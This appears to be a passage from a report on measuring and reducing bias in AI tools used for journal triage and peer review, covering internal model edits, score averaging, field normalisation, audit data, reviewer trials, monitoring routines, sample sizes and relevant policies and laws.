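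They tested this on four open models. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even with the realistic prompts where the instructions had failed. The edit also worked when the résumés gave no racially distinctive name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. This is encouraging because the researchers had derived the direction from different, artificial examples. Earlier researchers used a related method on two small models, but it only about halved racial bias, and their edits transferred poorly between prompts.

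The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This edit requires access to the model's internals, so a journal can't make it to a model that it reaches only through a company's website or programming interface. A vendor that runs an open model could, but it would need a direction for institutional prestige, and there appears to be no published test of one on manuscripts. A direction that captures only prestige may be difficult to find, because famous universities tend to appear alongside large studies and polished writing in the text that models learn from. Removing "prestige" might therefore also remove some of the model's ability to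 recognise good work. The vendor should check that the edited model still lowers its score when someone plants a serious error in a paper.

Deleting names and affiliations is simpler and easier to verify than editing the model's internals. Internal edits could be more useful for signals that are part of the research, such as a study site that reveals the authors' country.

### Averaging repeated scores

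To see what averaging several runs does, it helps to split a score into three parts:

score = *q* + *b* + *e*

Here *q* is the score the paper deserves, *b* is the model's consistent bias for or against papers of that kind, and *e* is an error that changes from run to run. Averaging *k* runs divides the typical size of *e* by √*k* but leaves *b* unchanged, because *b* is the same in every run.

Thelwall averaged five runs per article because averaged scores agree better with experts' grades than single scores do. The differences between topics remained.

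Averaging can even make a penalty more decisive for a particular paper. Take a manuscript that deserves a score half a point above the cut-off, and suppose the tool takes 0.7 points off papers from little-known universities. Suppose also that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, as Georgantas found with a one-paragraph prompt. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the paper falls below the cut-off is:

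| Runs averaged | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 53% | 10 points |
| 5 | 34% | 56% | 22 points |
| 25 | 19% | 64% | 45 points |

When the tool is run once, the outcome for this paper depends mostly on luck, and the penalty has only a small effect. Running it 25 times makes luck matter much less, so the penalty usually decides the outcome. Across all submissions, the penalty causes about as many papers to be lost as before, but the losses fall more heavily on papers just above the cut-off.

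Averaging several runs is still worthwhile, since no author should get a bad review because of one unlucky run, and the only cost is the fee for the extra runs. But a journal should not expect it to work as well as asking more people. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that human reviews became moderately reliable after averaging three or more independent reviewers, whereas five runs of one model are more like asking the same reviewer five times.

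### Combining different models

Averaging scores from several models can reduce bias, but the benefit depends on how far the models share the same errors. If one model overrates laboratory studies by 0.4 points and another underrates them by 0.4, the average is about right, but if both overrate them by 0.4, the average is also 0.4 too high.

Suppose that *n* models have errors of the same typical size, σ, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is:

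σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If models' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging two models reduces the typical error by 29%, and averaging ten reduces it by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reductions are only 5% and 9%.

Models seem to make similar mistakes. In Gloire and Mitra's experiment, Qwen and Llama combined identified 41.8% of authors, compared with 42.3% for Qwen alone, because the two models tended to be wrong about the same papers. Letting one model revise the other's guesses reduced the figure to 35.3%. Guessing authors is a different task from scoring papers, but Thelwall's scores suggest the same. The average scores of his 15 journals correlated at 0.93 or higher between any two combinations of model and input, though some of that agreement must reflect real differences between the journals.

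Combining models is most promising for biases that differ in direction from model to model. In the identity-swap audits, some models favoured women's names and others men's, so an average might be close to neutral. Nearly all the models favoured elite universities, so averaging would keep that bias.

The journal also has to put the scores on the same scale first. In Thelwall's study, Gemma 3 gave full texts an average score of 2.94, while GPT-OSS gave 2.61. This difference doesn't affect the ranking if both models score every paper, but it distorts the ranking if one model fails on some papers and the journal averages the remaining scores. A model whose scores are more spread out will also have more influence on the ranking. The journal can fix both problems by subtracting each model's average from its scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

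### Comparing papers only within their field

Some biases affect a whole field about equally, and a journal can remove those without knowing what caused them. Thelwall and Kurt would divide each score by its field's average, and a fuller version also allows for the spread of scores within the field:

adjusted score = (score − field average) / field standard deviation

In Thelwall's results, GPT-OSS gave abstracts from the journal *Viruses* an average score of 2.69 and abstracts from *Medicina*, a general medical journal, an average of 2.21. A paper scoring 2.45 would be 0.24 points below the *Viruses* average but 0.24 above the *Medicina* average. A publisher that applied one cut-off to both journals would send far more papers to review from *Viruses* than from *Medicina*.

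Scores can still carry useful information about quality after this adjustment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that Gemma scored papers from the *Journal of Finance*, ranked 7th in economics, above those from the *Journal of Corporate Finance*, ranked 42nd. If journal rank is a fair guide to quality, the model could separate stronger from weaker papers within one subfield.

The adjustment also removes any real differences between fields. A publisher comparing submissions to separate journals may accept that, because each journal has its own pages to fill. An editor choosing between submissions from two fields for the same pages should first ask specialists to grade a sample from each field.

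Broad groups still leave clinical trials competing with genetics papers, while small groups have less certain averages. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 25 past papers has a chance error of 0.6 points, which would affect every new paper in that group. With 400 papers, the error falls to 0.15 points. The journal should also assign each paper's field before it sees the score. If authors choose the field, they will learn to pick the one with the weakest competition.

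### Keeping identity data for auditors

If a journal anonymizes manuscripts by deleting every author's country and institution, nobody can later check whether papers from some countries still get lower scores. This might happen because the model is reacting to the papers' topic or language.

A journal can hide identity data from the tool and still keep it for audits. Journals have long done something similar on paper. Snodgrass describes a separate cover sheet that gives editors the authors' names and never goes to the reviewers. In software, the submission system can give each manuscript a random number, store the authors' details under that number in a locked file, and send the tool only the text with those details removed. An auditor who plays no part in decisions can then match the scores to the details and report averages for groups large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

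The conference experiments followed this principle. Tomkins and colleagues hid authors' names from half of the reviewers but kept a record of them, and Uchida collected data on authors' seniority, institution and gender to measure gaps between groups. Without these data, neither study could have shown that anonymity made a difference.

A journal can go further with software, because scoring a paper again takes little effort. It can score a sample of submissions both with and without the author line, use only the anonymous score for decisions, and give both scores to the auditor. The difference between them shows how much bias anonymity prevents. Tomkins and colleagues required that their experiment not affect a paper's chance of acceptance, and this design meets that standard as long as the editor does not see the named score.

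The locked file has its own drawbacks. Authors may not want to state their gender or ethnicity, and guessing either from a name produces errors. A leak would be embarrassing, so the journal should collect only what the audit needs. Country, institution and career stage are a sensible start, since authors already enter the first two on most submission forms.

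## Keeping editors in charge and monitoring the tool in use

Publishers often answer worries about bias by promising that a person makes the final decision. This protects authors only if that person sometimes disagrees with the tool for good reasons. At one conference, AI feedback led many reviewers to rewrite their reviews but barely changed their scores. At another, reviews written with AI help had slightly higher scores and probably got some borderline papers accepted. Neither study covered desk rejections by journal editors, so a journal has to measure for itself how much its editors rely on the tool. Most journals can't collect enough papers alone to check whether the mistakes that remain after editors' review affect some authors more than others.

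### How far AI advice moves reviewers

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial at ICLR 2025 of a tool that read new reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. It suggested making vague comments specific, pointed out where the paper already answered a question, and flagged rude remarks. The researchers randomly chose papers to have all, half or none of their reviews checked, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

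Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. These groups are not quite alike, because the first excludes reviews that the tool rated as already good enough. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all the reviews chosen for feedback, still more than twice the control rate.

The effect on verdicts was much smaller. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed one of their scores, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is roughly what one would expect from a tool that commented on the wording of reviews rather than the merit of papers, and the trial doesn't show how reviewers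 would respond to software that rated a paper as weak. It does show that reviewers take advice from software, and that some copy it word for word. In one example that Thakkar and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer pasted two of the tool's suggested questions into the review.

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied reviewers who had chosen to use AI at ICLR 2024. Using the detector GPTZero, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews were written with AI help. Scores in these reviews averaged 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than scores in human reviews of the same papers.

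To see whether this affected decisions, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews and identical scores from the other reviewers. The conference accepted papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often overall and 4.9 points more often when the other scores were borderline.

AI help was not assigned at random, so lenient reviewers may have been more likely to use it. A detector's result also does not show whether the model formed the judgement or only corrected the English. But if the effect is real, neither the human reviewers responsible for the reviews nor the human chairs who made the decisions prevented it. The ICML 2026 trial described earlier found almost no change in scores or decisions when reviewers could make limited use of LLMs, so the effect is not inevitable.

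Reviewers report little influence from AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of committee members at AAAI-26, where every paper received an AI review. Of those who answered, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% disagreed. The survey was voluntary, and people do not always notice what has influenced them. Only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs, whose job is the closest to a journal editor's. Because every paper had an AI review, there was also no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed any decisions. Withholding AI reviews from a random tenth of papers would have provided one.

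### Finding out whether editors really decide

An editor at triage may be easier to sway than these reviewers. The editor often works quickly and alone, with no second reviewer to disagree, and may see a score before reading the paper. But an editor who has desk-rejected papers for ten years may trust a machine less than a first-time reviewer would.

A journal can measure how much a score influences editors by hiding it on a random half of submissions until the editor has recorded a provisional decision. Suppose editors reject 60% of low-scoring papers when they can't see the score and 78% when they can. Showing the score then causes 18 more rejections per hundred low-scoring papers, even though an editor made every decision. In the half with hidden scores, the journal can also count how often editors change their minds once they see the score, and for which authors.

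The share of recommendations that editors overrule is hard to interpret. If they overrule only 2%, the tool may nearly always be right, or the editors may have stopped reading the papers. The journal could find out which by running a training exercise that gives some good papers deliberately low scores. An editor who agrees with all of those scores is not checking them. The exercise would use past manuscripts, so it would not harm any author.

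Editors can also reintroduce bias when they overrule the tool. For example, a tool might flag equally good papers from famous and little-known universities at the same rate. If editors then clear 12% of the flagged papers from famous universities but only 4% of the others, the journal's decisions will be biased even though the tool passes an identity-swap audit. Hiding the authors' names when editors review flagged papers would help prevent this.

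### What AAAI-26 and Springer Nature have tested

The AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. GPT-5 examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar each and were all finished in less than a day. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

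Biswas and colleagues describe one check for bias. A second model, o4-mini, read the finished reviews and flagged any whose judgements might reflect gender, geography or similar factors. It also flagged other problems, such as offensive language. People then read the flagged reviews and found papers that revealed their authors' identities and a few with possible ethical problems. The researchers do not mention finding any biased reviews.

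This check could catch an insulting remark about a country, but it would probably miss a review that was too harsh, because the second model never saw the papers and could not tell whether the criticism was deserved. Author anonymity reduced the risk of bias based on names, but not the risk of bias based on topic or language. The account of the quality checks does not include a comparison of reviews across authors' countries, institutions or genders. The conference could still make this comparison by counting the serious criticisms in AI reviews of papers with similar human scores.

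Some of the system's settings also deserve a test. The model was instructed to look for related work at top-tier venues and disregard preprints when judging significance. This keeps out unreliable sources, but it could also cause the model to miss relevant work in regional journals or in fields that publish elsewhere. The search tool's location was set to the United States, and in the audits of expert recommendations, naming a country alone changed which experts were recommended. Outsiders cannot check the full instructions because the organisers withheld them to prevent authors from gaming the system.

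In *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026), the two companies announced on 26 October that they were testing a prototype assistant built on Google's Gemini models. It is meant to help reviewers navigate a manuscript and notice parts that need closer attention. It runs in Springer Nature's private system to keep manuscripts confidential.

The announcement includes no bias tests, which is unsurprising for a prototype, and the partners promise updates as testing continues. They should test what the assistant draws reviewers' attention to, since a tool can influence a verdict without giving a score. If it flags six possible faults in an interview study and two in an equally sound laboratory study, reviewers will probably find more to criticise in the interview study.

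When Springer Nature launched its screening tool in January 2025, it was trying the tool on more than 100 journals and over 100,000 submissions, according to *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool*. That is plenty of data for comparing errors between countries or fields, if the publisher has reliable judgements of which alerts were wrong.

### The case for using AI reviews more widely

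The best argument for wider use is that AI reviews have become very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared them with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality.

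Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 judged which review of each paper was better, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing who wrote each review. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. King and Worthington also had human reviews rewritten in the AI's style to check whether style alone explained GPT-5.5's judgments.

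Earlier comparisons were more mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. In the AAAI-26 survey, respondents rated AI reviews better at finding technical errors but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, they most often criticised the AI reviews' judgement of novelty and significance. When Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in published papers, their system caught 64% overall but only 45% of those concerning significance. This is a weakness for triage because editors often have to decide whether a sound paper is important enough.

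King and Worthington's result is strong evidence about the quality of feedback but provides little evidence about fairness. The service removed the authors' identities from every manuscript, so a preference for famous universities could not have appeared. The judges compared two reviews of the same paper, while a test of fairness has to compare how a reviewer treats different papers, or different versions of one. The human reviewers were also told not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the study did not test desk rejection. King and Worthington note that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

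Given this evidence, a journal could reasonably offer authors an AI review but let only people reject papers. An author who would otherwise get a two-line rejection after six weeks might welcome a thorough review the next day.

### Could a biased tool still be fairer than people?

A tool can have some bias and still improve on the people it assists. The author's name had a large effect on human reviewers in the finance experiment, while the university had only a small effect on an LLM editor's scores in the audit of *PNAS* papers. The two tests measured different things, but they make it plausible that some tools are less biased than some reviewers. Software is also easier to test than an editor.

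Whether adding the tool makes decisions fairer depends on how the journal uses it. Suppose an editor gives the tool's score a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*. If the editor's bias is *b*ₑ and the tool's is *b*ₜ, then:

combined bias = (1 − *w*) × *b*ₑ + *w* × *b*ₜ

If the editor takes 2 points off papers from little-known universities, the tool takes off 0.7, and both count equally, the combined penalty is 1.35 points. The decision is then fairer than it would be if the editor made it alone, even though the tool is also biased.

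The result is different if a paper has to pass both the tool and the editor. Suppose an editor would pass 50% of papers from famous universities and 45% of equally good papers from elsewhere, a relative shortfall of 10%. The tool passes 80% and 76%, a shortfall of 5%. If the two decide independently, 40% of the first group and 34.2% of the second pass both. The shortfall grows to 14.5%, even though the tool is only half as biased as the editor. Many triage tools work more like this second case, because they flag papers for rejection before the editor has read them in full.

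Journals that use the same tool may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three journals wrongly rejects a good paper 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject the same good paper 0.8% of the time. If they use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, all three will reject it 20% of the time. The real gap would be narrower because human editors share some prejudices too, but an author can usually hope that the next editor will see things differently. Publishers could keep some of that variety in judgment by using different models at competing journals.

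### A monitoring routine

Testing before launch cannot catch everything, because submissions change, vendors update their models and editors get used to the tool. A journal could follow this routine:

1. **Keep a log.** For each manuscript, record the score, the model version and prompt, whether the editor saw the score before deciding, the decision, and the reason for overruling the tool.
2. **Review some low-scoring papers anyway.** Send a random sample to reviewers who do not know the score or why they received the paper.
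3. **Compare mistakes between groups.** Match the results to the authors' country, institution and career stage in the locked file, and to the paper's topic and method.
4. **Test every update before using it.** Run the old and new versions on the same set of past manuscripts, including some with swapped author details and planted errors.
5. **Offer appeals.** Tell authors that a tool was involved, and give the appeal to a second editor who has not seen the score.

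A busy journal will be most tempted to skip the second step, because it uses reviewers' time on papers that look weak. Without it, the journal learns about weak papers that the tool let through but never about good ones that it stopped. The sample must be random, because if editors pick the papers that look promising, the results will reflect their taste as much as the tool's performance.

The sample gives an estimate of the share of rejected papers that were good, but authors care more about the share of good papers that were rejected. The journal can calculate the second share by combining the sample with counts from the log. Suppose it rejects 1,000 low-scoring papers from each of two groups, and the sample suggests that 10% of the first group's and 15% of the second's were good. The journal then rejected about 100 good papers from the first group and 150 from the second. If 400 good papers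 from the first group and 350 from the second passed, the journal lost about 20% of the first group's good papers and 30% of the second's.

For the fourth step, the journal should ask the vendor for notice of any change to the model. It can also introduce any new version gradually. AAAI-26 ran the main review stages on 30% of its papers first, and people inspected the output before the organisers processed the rest.

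Appeals help individual authors but are a poor way to measure bias. Senior authors who write confident English are probably more willing to argue with an editor than doctoral students are. If the journal counted only successful appeals, the tool could appear to make most of its mistakes on papers by the people best placed to complain.

### How many papers a comparison needs

The number of papers needed depends mostly on how small a difference the journal wants to detect. If the true shares of wrongly rejected papers in two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average, the number to sample from each group is about:

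*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Wrongly rejected in one group | Wrongly rejected in the other | Sampled papers needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |

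Distinguishing 10% from 15% therefore takes 1,372 papers in total, or 2,744 reviews if each paper gets two. A single journal would struggle to collect that many. *Business and Information Systems Engineering* received 602 submissions in 2025 (Blake, 2026, *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*). If a journal of about that size gave low scores to 40% of its submissions and sent a tenth of those to review, it would sample 24 papers a year. If those papers were split evenly between two groups, reaching 1,372 would take 57 years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

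About 29 such journals could finish in two years by pooling their results, if they used the same model, prompt and standard for deciding that a paper was wrongly rejected. They should also agree in advance when to analyse the data and which groups to compare, since checking many groups every month would produce false alarms. A large publisher could do this across its own journals.

Small journals can still run less demanding tests on their own, such as an identity-swap audit. Even a sample of 24 low-scoring papers is useful. If reviewers think eight of them are good, the journal can tell that its cut-off is too high without comparing groups.

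### What the current rules require

Publishing bodies have many rules about AI, but most concern what authors must declare and who is accountable. Blake cites a tracker of 50 publisher and society policies from October and November 2026, in which 45 required disclosure of AI use and 46 ruled out AI as an author.

| Body | Disclosure | Human decisions | Bias audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | Undisclosed AI use can be grounds for retraction, as Blake reports | Editors may not use generative AI for assessments or decisions, as Boos reports | None mentioned by Blake or Boos |
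| Springer Nature | Appropriate declarations of AI use | No delegating peer review to AI | None in the announcement |
| Elsevier | A separate AI declaration before the references, as Blake reports | Specialists review submissions flagged by its integrity tool, as Blake reports | None mentioned by Blake |
| University Press Charter | Transparency about publishing services and choices | Human judgement at the centre | None among the announced commitments |

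In *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* (September 2026), the publisher says it now considers how someone used AI, how much it could affect the result, and whether a person kept proper oversight. It treats language polishing as relatively low-risk and still forbids any use that replaces accountable human judgement. This is sensible, but triage tools come close to the forbidden use. An editor who approves forty flags in ten minutes has arguably given up that judgement, while one who reads every flagged paper has kept it. An editor formally makes the decision in both cases, so somebody has to check the log to tell them apart.

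Smaller publishers can be stricter. In its *AI policy for book authors*, UCL Press tells editors and peer reviewers not to upload proposals or manuscripts to generative AI tools, partly because review materials may contain personal information. This protects confidentiality and also rules out most informal use of a chatbot for triage.

Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched the University Press Charter in November 2026. The Society for Scholarly Publishing's *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026) counts 108 signatories from 26 countries, while the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026) counts 138 from 31. The signatories commit to putting quality above volume, developing responsible approaches to AI and keeping human judgement at the centre.

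The charter also invites signatories to demonstrate the steps they have taken, which could be its most useful feature. A press that uses a scoring tool could publish how often its editors overrule the tool and how many papers in a sample of rejections turned out to be good. Presses could also pool their papers to get a large enough sample. If 108 of them used the same tool and each contributed 13 suitable papers, they would have 1,404, enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%.

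### Laws that might apply

The two European laws most likely to matter were not written with journals in mind. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and university admissions, but does not list journal peer review among them. Those duties would therefore probably not apply to a triage tool, although publications strongly affect who gets hired.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people some protection from decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. It is unclear whether the effects of a desk rejection are significant enough to qualify. A rejection is a minor setback for a professor, but it could keep a researcher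 on a short contract from getting their next job.

This law may still apply when a human makes the decision in name only. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the law might apply to a publisher whose editors nearly always follow a manuscript score, even if a person clicks "reject". The analogy is untested for journals, and a publisher with European authors should take legal advice.

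Blake reports that the US Office of Research Integrity advised in August 2026 against basing a finding of misconduct solely on AI detectors. That guidance would help an author accused of fraud, but it does not cover a paper that a journal rejects for a low score.
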